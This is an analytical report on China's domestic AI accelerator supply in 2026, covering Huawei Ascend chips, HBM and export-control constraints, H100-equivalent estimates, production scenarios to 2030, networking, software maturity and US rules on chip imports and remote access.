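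### Bonding tools and export controls

Hybrid bonding suits China's position because companies there can still buy most of the machines. Epoch AI summarises the controls as follows:

| Step | Main foreign suppliers | Export-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Etching TSVs | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam Research only |
| Filling TSVs with metal | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
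| Thinning wafers | Disco, Accretech | Limited restrictions |
| Attaching wafers to temporary carriers | SUSS MicroTec, EV Group | No |
| Wafer-to-wafer bonding | EV Group | No |
| Die-to-wafer bonding | Besi, Applied Materials | No |
| Checking alignment and defects | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

American companies such as Applied Materials and KLA need a licence to supply advanced factories. The Austrian company EV Group and the Dutch company Besi have more freedom.

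Epoch AI argues that two layers can be stacked using only steps that export controls don't cover, and that the controls matter more for three or more layers. But the Kirin 9050 Pro needs through-silicon vias (TSVs) even though it has only two layers, so Huawei must have a way to make them. TSVs require etching and deposition, the two steps where Chinese toolmakers are strongest, so the controls may not limit Huawei much.

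China also has experience with hybrid bonding. YMTC uses it in flash memory, although memory runs cooler than logic and tolerates more defects. Naura introduced a hybrid bonder in March 2026. China is also buying more from foreign suppliers. Its share of Besi's revenue rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter, but Besi sells other packaging machines too, so the increase doesn't show how many bonders went to Huawei's suppliers.

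### Nvidia's head start

Huawei plans to use LogicFolding in several generations of phone chips before the Ascend 990 becomes the first folded accelerator in 2030. The Ascend 950, 960, 970 and 980 will have unfolded logic. Making phone chips in high volume lets Huawei work on improving its yield. Stacking logic alone adds computing circuits without lengthening the die's edges, which limit memory bandwidth. Huawei also wants to bond memory directly to logic later, so that bandwidth could grow with the die's area instead.

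Nvidia reportedly plans to stack logic in its Feynman accelerators in 2028, using TSMC's A16 process. TSMC says A16 is 8–10% denser than its N2P process and schedules volume production for the last quarter of 2026, according to the VLSI Symposium's *2026 VLSI Technical Tipsheet* (2026). Epoch AI calculates that two layers of A16 would hold more than 500 MTr/mm². The unfolded Ascend 970, also planned for 2028, would have about 138 MTr/mm², so Nvidia's lead in density per footprint would grow from twofold to nearly fourfold.

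The Ascend 990 would narrow that gap somewhat. If it matched the normalised density that Huawei projects for its 2030 phone chip, 215 MTr/mm², Nvidia's Feynman would be about 2.3 times as dense. That ratio is slightly worse for Huawei than today's, and Nvidia could be selling Feynman's successor by then.

Nvidia's schedule isn't certain either. Feynman would have the same heat and power problems as a folded Ascend, and its second layer might use an older process, as the MI450X's does. But even if Feynman were delayed to 2030 and both companies stacked two layers, each of TSMC's layers would still be roughly twice as dense.

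## How much AI compute the domestic supply adds up to

Huawei's 2026 accelerators differ in memory, logic silicon and speed, so the number of packages is a poor guide to their combined computing power. Analysts instead convert each accelerator to its equivalent in Nvidia H100s, a chip that began shipping in 2022, and add up the results. By this measure, all Chinese designers probably supply the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s in 2026, roughly 5% of what Nvidia supplies. Much of the Chinese supply still depends on foreign parts.

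### The H100-equivalent

To get a chip's value in H100-equivalents (H100e), analysts divide its peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second (TFLOPS) in FP8, an 8-bit format, and the Ascend 950 performs about 1,000:

1,000 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 0.51 H100e

The Ascend 910C can't calculate in FP8, so Epoch AI compares its speed with the H100's on 16-bit numbers (FP16). The 910C reaches about 780 TFLOPS and the H100 reaches 989, which makes the 910C worth 0.79 H100e. The 910C therefore counts for more than its successor, mainly because it has 1,330 mm² of logic silicon, while the successor has 800 mm².

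The unit ignores memory. The 950PR and the 950DT both count as 0.51, although the 950DT can generate text for a single user 2.5 times as fast. The unit also leaves out power consumption, software and the links between chips. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips are further behind Nvidia's in practice than on paper, because Huawei's software is less mature. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index that compares hardware for running trained models and also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

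### Ascend and Nvidia chips compared

The table gives peak speeds in PFLOPS (1 PFLOPS is 1,000 TFLOPS). FP4 is a 4-bit format that trades accuracy for speed, and the 910C and H100 don't support it.

| Chip | Available | FP8 | FP4 | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | 0.78 (FP16) | – | 128 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 1 | 2 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 1 | 2 | 96 or 144 | 4 |
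| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 (planned) | 2 | 4 | 288 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 960PR | Third quarter of 2027 (planned) | 2 | 8 | 192 | 2.4 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 (planned) | 3.6 | 14 | 288 | 14.4 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 2 | – | 80 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 288 | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | Late 2026 | 17.5 | 35 | 288 | 22 |

The figures for the 960 and 970 come from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), a Russian report on the roadmap Huawei presented in September. Nvidia's FP8 speeds and memory sizes come from its own specifications.

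The 950DT has half the H100's arithmetic speed but slightly more memory bandwidth. The B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950DT in FP4 and has twice the bandwidth. The planned 960DT and 970 would also be closer to Nvidia's Rubin in bandwidth than in arithmetic speed, but the 960PR would not, because its memory is slower.

Some products fall short of the announced figures. According to TrendForce, the Atlas 350, a card built on the 950PR, has 112 GB of memory and 1.4 terabytes per second of bandwidth, both an eighth below the roadmap. Huawei lists the card at only about 0.8 PFLOPS in FP8. Its chip has fewer active computing cores than the full 950PR, so the card may be a way to sell dies with defects.

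AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that Huawei's rotating chairman, David Wang, said on 17 September 2026 that the 960DT would launch in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. Huawei had planned to launch the 960 at the end of 2027. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead per chip to reach about 17.5 times in 2027, based on the FP4 speeds of Nvidia's Rubin and Huawei's 950. Rubin would be about 9 times as fast as the 960DT.

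Releasing the 960DT earlier wouldn't necessarily increase the total supply of computing power. One 960DT needs as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as three 96 GB 950DTs. Three 950DTs would together provide 3 PFLOPS in FP8 and 12 TB/s of memory bandwidth, while one 960DT provides 2 PFLOPS and 9.6 TB/s. If HBM limits production, switching to the 960DT would reduce total FP8 computing power by a third, although customers would have fewer chips to link together.

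Huawei also changed its plans for the 970. In 2025 it announced 4 PFLOPS in FP8 and 8 in FP4, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. Its new figures are 10% lower than those in FP8 and 75% higher in FP4. Because H100e is based on FP8 performance, the 970's value falls from 2.0 to 1.8 H100e, even though the chip would run 4-bit models much faster than Huawei first planned.

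### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's production by adding up the accelerators that each source of memory could support. Multiplying the units by 0.51 or 0.79 gives their computing power:

| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Probably Chinese, not HBM | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, mostly stockpiled | 430,000 | 339,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
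| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | about 880,000 |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips worth 23 million H100e in the same year, so Huawei's output is 3.8% of Nvidia's. At the extremes of the confidence intervals, the share reaches only 6%.

Besides Nvidia, American suppliers include Broadcom, which develops TPU accelerators with Google. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice Huawei's output for the whole year.

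The estimate of 1.5 million units matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship that many in 2026. The match only partly confirms the estimate, because half of the units in the model are 950PRs, and the model takes their number from another press report about Huawei's plans. If Huawei set a target it couldn't meet, both figures would be too high.

The total would fall by about 74,000 H100e if all the 950PRs were the slower version in the Atlas 350, and by another 121,000 if Chinese HBM came too late for any 950DTs in 2026. With both reductions, Huawei's output would be about 685,000 H100e, or 3% of Nvidia's.

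In the model, China could repeat about 500,000 H100e of the 2026 supply. This part consists of the 950PRs and the 950DTs with Chinese HBM, whose logic and memory probably both come from Chinese factories. Most of the rest comes from 910Cs, which use up foreign memory and TSMC dies that Huawei can't easily replace.

Huawei's sales figures offer a rough check on the number of 910Cs. Wang said the company had shipped more than 1,000 "supernodes", systems that link many accelerators, to over 370 customers. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) specifies that these were 910C systems. Each can hold up to 384 chips, so they contain at most about 400,000 in total. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei had made 610,000 910Cs by the end of 2025 and would add 430,000 in 2026. Both figures could be right if Huawei sold many of the chips in smaller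 servers, but the supernode sales alone don't confirm Epoch AI's higher figure.

### Three scenarios up to 2030

Epoch AI also estimates how much Huawei could produce under different assumptions about its memory supply:

| Scenario | Year | Huawei's output (H100e) | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese HBM only | 2026 | about 120,000 | 0.5% |
| Chinese HBM only | 2028 | just under 1 million | about 1% |
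| Chinese HBM plus ten times as much smuggled HBM | 2028 | about 11 million | about 11% |
| Very rapid growth in Chinese HBM | 2030 | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

The first scenario is narrower than "domestic production" because it leaves out the 950PR. Including that chip would raise the 2026 share from 0.5% to about 2%. The scenario also assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028, as other Chinese designers compete for it. Nvidia's output is more than 20 times Huawei's even at the extremes of the wide confidence intervals.

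The smuggling scenario is a thought experiment. It would require about 2.7 billion gigabytes of smuggled memory, or 13 times the foreign HBM that China stockpiled in 2024. At $15 per gigabyte, this would cost more than $40 billion, which Epoch AI considers implausible.

For 2030, Epoch AI assumes that China starts 2 million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM, 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. It also assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, with 384 GB of memory and an FP4 speed of 16 PFLOPS. If the chip's FP8 speed is half that, each one equals about 4 H100e and the scenario requires 3 to 4.5 million chips. Huawei's new roadmap lists an FP8 speed of 7.2 PFLOPS for the 980, which would lower the result by 10%.

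Making that many large chips would also take a lot of logic wafers. The assumed 980 is eight times as fast as the 950 in FP8. If 20% of that gain came from a denser process and the rest from more silicon, each 980 would need as much silicon as 13 of the 950's 400 mm² dies. At the 35% yield assumed for those dies, the scenario would take between 67,000 and 100,000 wafers a month. China probably had capacity for only 20,000 to 50,000 a month at the start of 2026. Better yields and designs would reduce the number of wafers needed, but the scenario seems to require a large expansion in advanced logic as well as memory.

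### From scarce memory to weaker chips

Epoch AI splits the production gap in the scenario with only Chinese HBM into two factors:

gap in computing power = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total computing power | about 200× | about 100× |

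In 2026 Huawei's main problem is the small supply of Chinese HBM. By 2028 CXMT should be making much more of it, but Nvidia's chips will provide far more computing power per gigabyte. If Huawei had as much memory as Nvidia in 2028, Nvidia would still supply nine times as much computing power.

The second factor depends heavily on the design of Rubin Ultra, the chip that Epoch AI expects to make up most of Nvidia's production in 2028. Early reports put its memory at 1 terabyte. Because memory has become scarce, Nvidia is reportedly considering versions with as little as 192 GB, and the model uses 256 GB. At 1 terabyte per chip, the same memory would supply only a quarter as many chips, so Nvidia would have about a quarter as much computing power per gigabyte, and the total gap would be closer to 25 times than 100. Much of the shift towards performance per chip therefore comes from the assumption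 that Nvidia uses its memory more sparingly.

Huawei could do the same. An Ascend 960 with 144 GB of HBM instead of 288 GB would let Huawei make twice as many chips from the same HBM supply. Huawei would also need twice as many logic dies, so SMIC's wafer supply could become the limit.

### The gap in memory bandwidth

Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips can read their memory, than on arithmetic speed. A 950DT has half the arithmetic speed of an H100 but 1.2 times the bandwidth (4 TB/s against 3.35 TB/s). Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its shipments would have the combined bandwidth of 0.3 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million in 2028. That is 1.4% and 3.2% of Nvidia's total, compared with 0.5% and about 1% for arithmetic.

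By the same method, all 1.5 million accelerators in the 2026 estimate together have the bandwidth of about 1.15 million H100s, or between 5% and 6% of Nvidia's total. Nvidia's total is therefore about 18 times larger in bandwidth, compared with 26 times in arithmetic. The bandwidth ratio is a better guide to generating text, and the arithmetic ratio is a better guide to reading long prompts or training models.

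Buyers may get as much bandwidth per dollar from Huawei as from Nvidia. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's B300 sells for $40,000 and Huawei's 950DT for $20,000, though the 950DT's price is a guess. At those prices, both chips provide 0.2 gigabytes per second per dollar, while the B300 provides 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. 虎嗅's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reported in October that quotes for the 950DT had risen by 20–50% in two months. An increase of that size from $20,000 would make Nvidia cheaper on both measures.

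### Why other estimates differ

Published figures for Huawei's annual Ascend output range from 200,000 to 1.6 million, partly because they count different things. The lowest comes from Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, who told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* relays Bloomberg's report on Huawei's plans.

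| Origin | Year | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler | 2025 | At most 200,000 | Production capacity |
| Bloomberg | 2025 | About 300,000 | 910Cs only |
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 805,000 | Shipments, including foreign dies and memory |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 | Production, including foreign dies and memory |
| Bloomberg | 2026 | Up to 1.6 million | Dies, not packages |
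| Patel and colleagues | 2026 | 250,000–300,000 | Packages with Chinese HBM |
| *Wall Street Journal* | 2026 | 1.5 million | Expected shipments |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | Packages with any memory |

Kessler may not have counted accelerators that Huawei could build from its stock of TSMC dies, which would explain part of the difference for 2025. However, Patel and colleagues called a reported figure of 200,000 far too low and thought SMIC's own capacity was also much higher. Bloomberg's figure for the 910C is less than half of their 653,000, and nobody has explained the difference. It would nearly disappear if the 653,000 were single dies, but Patel and colleagues describe them as finished units.

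Bloomberg's figure of 1.6 million for 2026 counts dies, while the *Wall Street Journal*'s 1.5 million counts packages. Each 910C package contains two dies, so 1.6 million dies make at most 800,000 packages. The 1.5 million packages in Epoch AI's estimate would need 3 million dies. Either Huawei nearly doubled its plans after Bloomberg's 2025 report, or one of the figures is wrong.

Patel and colleagues and Epoch AI nearly agree on how many accelerators Chinese HBM can supply in 2026. Patel and colleagues forecast enough for 250,000–300,000, and Epoch AI forecasts enough for 240,000. The rest of the difference between their forecasts comes from foreign memory and the 950PR. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's output to fall in 2026 without smuggling, and their forecast did not account for a chip with slower memory like the 950PR.

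*China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, argues that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 wouldn't bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. This claim also depends on what counts as Huawei's output. It fits the scenario with only Chinese HBM, where a hundredfold increase from 120,000 H100e gives 12 million, but not Huawei's whole output for 2026, where the same increase from 880,000 gives 88 million, close to the total that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

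Huawei has published no production total. Huxiu (虎嗅) reports that another rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said Huawei's own data showed Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia in China, but that supply was still far below demand. Xu gave no market share or method. Huawei would not need to sell many chips to overtake Nvidia's current sales in China, because licensed H200 shipments brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion data-centre revenue in the quarter to July. Selling 45,000 Ascends at $20,000 each would bring in $900 million, more than Nvidia made from those shipments.

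### Adding the other Chinese designers

Few of Huawei's Chinese competitors have a published volume for 2026:

| Designer | Foundry | Evidence for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cambricon | SMIC, for up to 300,000 of the chips | Target of about 500,000 accelerators |
| MetaX | Chinese, not named | C600 in mass production since May |
| Biren | Hua Hong | Test chips on the new 7 nm line |
| Iluvatar CoreX | Not disclosed | Shipments to ByteDance |
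| Alibaba, Baidu | Not disclosed | No public figure |

The MetaX entry comes from *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), and 虎嗅 mentions Iluvatar CoreX's shipments. *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Chinese suppliers had 41% of the country's AI server market in 2025. Their share can grow even if they produce no more chips, because Nvidia may sell less. Many of the chips also contained foreign parts.

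With so few figures, the simplest way to reach a national total is to use Huawei's share. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80% of the computing power that Chinese designers produce:

880,000 ÷ 0.8 = 1.1 million H100e

This leaves 220,000 H100e for everyone else. If Cambricon delivered all 500,000 of its accelerators and each was worth 0.44 H100e, slightly less than a 950 is worth, Cambricon alone would account for all of that. In that case, Huawei's share would have to be below 80%.

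Cambricon may not have the memory to meet its target, though. If Huawei got 80% of the foreign HBM stockpile, all the other buyers shared 2.6 million stacks and have probably used many of them already. At 64 GB per accelerator, Cambricon would need 2 million such stacks. Chinese HBM wouldn't help much, because the 25% of CXMT's 2026 output that doesn't go to Huawei would supply only about 70,000 accelerators with 96 GB each.

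The national total could plausibly be between about 0.9 million and 1.7 million H100e. The low figure is the total after both corrections to Huawei's output, and the high one is the total if Huawei's output reaches 6% of Nvidia's. For comparison, the world's AI chips amounted to more than 15 million H100e in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. CFR calculates that importing 3 million H200s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s, would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

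## What AI developers can do with this supply

Chinese designers supply roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. How much developers get out of them depends on the network between the chips and on the software. Developers in China also use a lot of foreign computing power, so domestic output alone doesn't determine which models they can build.

### Linking weaker chips

A large model doesn't fit on one accelerator, so developers split it over many. These chips have to exchange results constantly, so manufacturers sell them in groups joined by a very fast network. Huawei makes up for weaker chips with larger groups. The table combines Epoch AI's figures for the networks with the chips' published speeds and memory, on the assumption that the largest system uses 950DTs.

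| | Nvidia NVL72 (B300) | CloudMatrix 384 (910C) | Atlas 950 SuperPoD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 | 384 | up to 8,192 |
| Peak speed (PFLOPS) | 324 in FP8 | 300 in FP16 | 8,192 in FP8 |
| Memory (TB) | 21 | 49 | 790–1,180 |
| Network speed per chip (TB/s) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Non-blocking | Yes | Yes | No |

In a non-blocking network, all the chips can send data at full speed at the same time. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 has such a network across its 16 racks, with copper cables inside each rack and optical links between them. Nvidia's fast network covers only a single rack, and between racks the speed per chip drops ninefold, to 0.1 TB/s.

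Huawei can't build a non-blocking network for 8,192 chips, so it arranges them in levels. A rack holds 64 chips, 16 racks form a pod of 1,024, and another layer of switches connects eight pods. Neighbouring chips have short, direct connections, while data for a distant chip passes through shared links that may be congested. The 1 TB/s in the table is therefore only the rate at which a chip can send data into the network. Epoch AI notes that Huawei hasn't published the bandwidth between the two halves of the system, which would show how well all the chips can work together on one task.

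Large groups of chips are best suited to mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. With 256 experts per layer, a 72-chip rack has to put three or four on each chip, while the CloudMatrix has more chips than experts, so each of its chips has fewer weights to store and read. The messages between experts are small, so a chip's link bandwidth matters less than how quickly it can send and receive many of them. The 8,192-chip system is much less suited to work that regularly moves large amounts of data between distant chips.

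Systems with more chips also break down more often. If each chip, with its share of the cables and switches, failed once in five years, a 72-chip rack would have a failure about every 25 days, and an 8,192-chip system would have one about every five hours.

Electricity is another cost. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that xAI's Colossus, a cluster of 200,000 Nvidia H100s and H200s, needed about 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. If each Ascend needed the same, including its share of networking and cooling, a CloudMatrix 384 would draw about 580 kilowatts and an 8,192-chip system about 12 megawatts. For the same rated computing performance, the 910C would use about a quarter more electricity than Colossus, and the 950 about twice as much, though the 950's smaller dies may need less power than this assumes. All the Ascends of 2026 would need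 a little over 2 gigawatts. Nvidia's latest chips are much more efficient than the H100, so Huawei's disadvantage against them is larger.

### CANN and CUDA

Most developers write their models in PyTorch, a programming framework that passes calculations to chip-specific software. On Nvidia's chips that software is CUDA. Huawei's equivalent for its Ascend chips, CANN, dates from 2018. According to *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of Ascend, CANN includes a library of ready-made calculations, a compiler and a library for communication between chips. An add-on to PyTorch translates each operation into a CANN routine.

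The translation works well as long as CANN has a fast routine for everything the model does. Developers often write their own routines for new kinds of models, usually for Nvidia first. The field study describes this problem in vLLM, a popular program for serving models. The Ascend version is a separate, quickly changing codebase that replaces large parts of the original. It supports only some of the features available on Nvidia's chips, and which ones depends on the version.

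In the best-known failure, DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI treats this as evidence of immature software, although unreliable chips or links could also have contributed. Training is harder on a system than serving because thousands of chips have to stay synchronized for weeks, whereas a service can send a user's request to another machine when one fails.

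CANN could improve quickly if more leading developers used it, since they would find its weaknesses and report them to Huawei. Nvidia's software improved in the same way. Epoch AI thinks this process has only just begun in China and that developers there still choose Nvidia when they can.

### Models built on Ascend

Developers have since published several examples of successful training on Ascend. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes a model for understanding and generating images that its developers trained, tested and served entirely on Ascend chips. Much of the code was easy to convert because importing a single module redirected its CUDA calls to Huawei's software. But the fast routine for the model's experts existed only for GPUs, so the developers rebuilt it with a CANN function. The main limit on training was the amount of memory on each chip.

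*SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports the post-training of DeepSeek's V4 models on one of Huawei's large Ascend systems. The developers updated all the weights, which puts heavy demands on the system's memory and network. But post-training refines an existing model and normally takes much less computing power than creating one, so this doesn't show that Ascend could have trained V4 from scratch.

Huawei researchers trained a large model, Pangu Ultra MoE, from scratch in 2025. *LAER-MoE* (2026), a study of more efficient training, cites their paper on the work, which is subtitled "How to Train Your Big MoE on Ascend NPUs". *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes how to run DeepSeek's models with their experts spread over many chips.

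Together, these papers show that training on Ascend is possible in 2026, including for large mixture-of-experts models. They are weaker evidence of how much extra work it takes, because developers rarely write papers about runs they abandoned.

### How long one training run takes

DeepSeek published the size of its V3 model of December 2024, which makes it a convenient example. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per active parameter and token:

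6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Suppose that a developer has one full system of 8,192 Ascend 950s, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second in FP8, and that the chips achieve 30% of this on average. This percentage is called utilisation, and 30% is an assumption:

3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (8,192 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3) ≈ 1.3 million seconds, or about 15 days

At 15% utilisation, the run would take a month. Either way, it would use only about half a percent of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

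The largest models need far more computing power. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power used for leading models has grown four- to fivefold per year, so a hundredfold increase takes about three years. A run 100 times as large as V3's would keep the same system busy for more than four years. With 100,000 chips, the run would take about four months and use 6% of Huawei's 2026 output. The developer would have to link 12 of the large systems over slower connections, which would probably lower utilisation.

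Chinese production is therefore large enough for a few very big training runs a year, if the software and networks work well at that scale.

### Serving users and running experiments

A model like V3 needs 74 billion operations to generate a token, at two operations per active parameter. Suppose 100 million people each receive 10,000 tokens a day, or a trillion tokens a day in all. A single 8,192-chip system could just about meet this demand at a utilisation of 10%, which is lower than in training because the chips often wait for memory.

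AI agents that work on a task for hours use many more tokens. If each of those people used a million tokens a day, the developer would need 100 such systems, or more than 800,000 chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 output of the 950DT, the version suited to generating text, to be only 320,000 chips. A country could therefore have enough chips to train an excellent model but too few to offer it to everyone who wants to use it.

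Developers also need computing power before the final training run, to test many changes to the model, the data and the training method. If a lab runs 500 experiments that each use 1% of the computing power of the final run, the experiments together use five times as much as the run itself. A lab that is short of chips can still finish its main model, but it has to test fewer ideas or wait longer for the results.

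### Nvidia chips inside China

Chinese developers had many Nvidia chips before the controls took effect. For example, Tencent's 2024 papers mention A100s, and a related research team used H100s.

New legal imports depended on two governments in 2026. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the American presumption against exporting chips like the H200 with case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register limit shipments of each product to China and Macau to half of what American customers receive. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), the chips went through the United States so that the American government could collect a 25% tariff.

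*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible in July. In August, Beijing began to approve imports case by case, and ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* (Tom's Hardware) adds that these chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which didn't have enough electricity for them.

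Sales then rose, but stopped within a few months. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed H200-generation chips to China in its third quarter, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 each, that is 80,000 chips, more than a third of Huawei's average quarterly output in H100-equivalents. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping the chips to China and that its forecast included no further sales.

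Beijing has been trying to increase the use of Chinese chips without leaving its companies short. In June, *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) reported on a draft five-year plan for a national network of data centres with 80% domestic technology. In July the government was pressing AI companies directly to buy more Chinese chips, according to *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms* (Liu, 2026). But in September the industry ministry asked ByteDance, Alibaba and others how many of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 workstation chips they wanted, and told some of them that it intended to approve the purchases. ByteDance wanted about a million because Huawei and other Chinese suppliers couldn't meet its needs, according to *China weighs allowing ByteDance and Alibaba to buy new Nvidia chips* (2026), which cites The Information. Demand for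 that many workstation chips strongly suggests that better ones were scarce.

### Rented and smuggled computing power

Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips in other countries. In guidance issued in May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that supplying advanced chips anywhere in the world to a company with a Chinese parent requires a licence. This requirement did not cover chips that a foreign company owns and a Chinese customer uses over the internet.

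A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide Chinese-owned companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. With the same assumptions as before, that many could train V3 in about 12 weeks, but they would be far too few to train a leading model or run a popular service.

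Linked data centres count as one, so operators can't avoid the limit by spreading the chips over several buildings. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for exporting advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned. Its stated purpose is to make it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models on American chips (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

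Nvidia had reportedly set its own limit shortly before, telling foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*).

Smuggling is much harder to measure. US authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Singapore has investigated whether servers that Megaspeed declared for Malaysia went on elsewhere (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology*). Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. At $40,000 each, that would buy up to 300,000 chips, but it is unclear how many, if any, reached China.

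The new rule will probably increase demand for Chinese accelerators before their makers can meet it. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* cites industry insiders who said supply could suffer in the short term, depending on enforcement and domestic manufacturers' capacity. The rule also makes it harder for some Chinese designers to use foreign foundries, which sends more of them to SMIC. China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

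### Does scarcity hold Chinese developers back?

Some of the best evidence that the chip shortage constrains Chinese AI developers comes from the developers themselves. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal of its own to research. Developers have a reason to complain about shortages, since doing so makes their results look more impressive and may persuade officials to approve imports. But ByteDance's wish for a million workstation chips also suggests that the shortage is a constraint.

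*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) was an early argument for the opposing view, that performance limits on chips don't work. It argued that better software can make up the difference, and that Chinese companies can stockpile, smuggle or rent stronger chips anyway. Its example was Hunyuan-Large, a model that Tencent released in November 2024 and said it had trained on H20s, chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the export rules. Gupta and colleagues found settings in the published code that were consistent with Tencent's account. They also identified methods that made the training efficient, including a mixture-of-experts design, 16-bit numbers and software that divides the model's data among many chips.

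The example shows that developers could build a good model within the limits of 2024. It is weaker evidence of what China could do with only its own chips, because TSMC made the H20 and the chip ran Nvidia's software. The H20 also had 96 GB of fast memory, more than the standard H100. Gupta and colleagues compared Hunyuan-Large mainly with other openly available models, which weren't necessarily the strongest at the time. American developers can also use the same efficient methods on many more chips.

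Distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, spares a developer many of the experiments needed to build the stronger model. But someone has to build that model first, and the developer still needs chips to serve its own model to millions of users.

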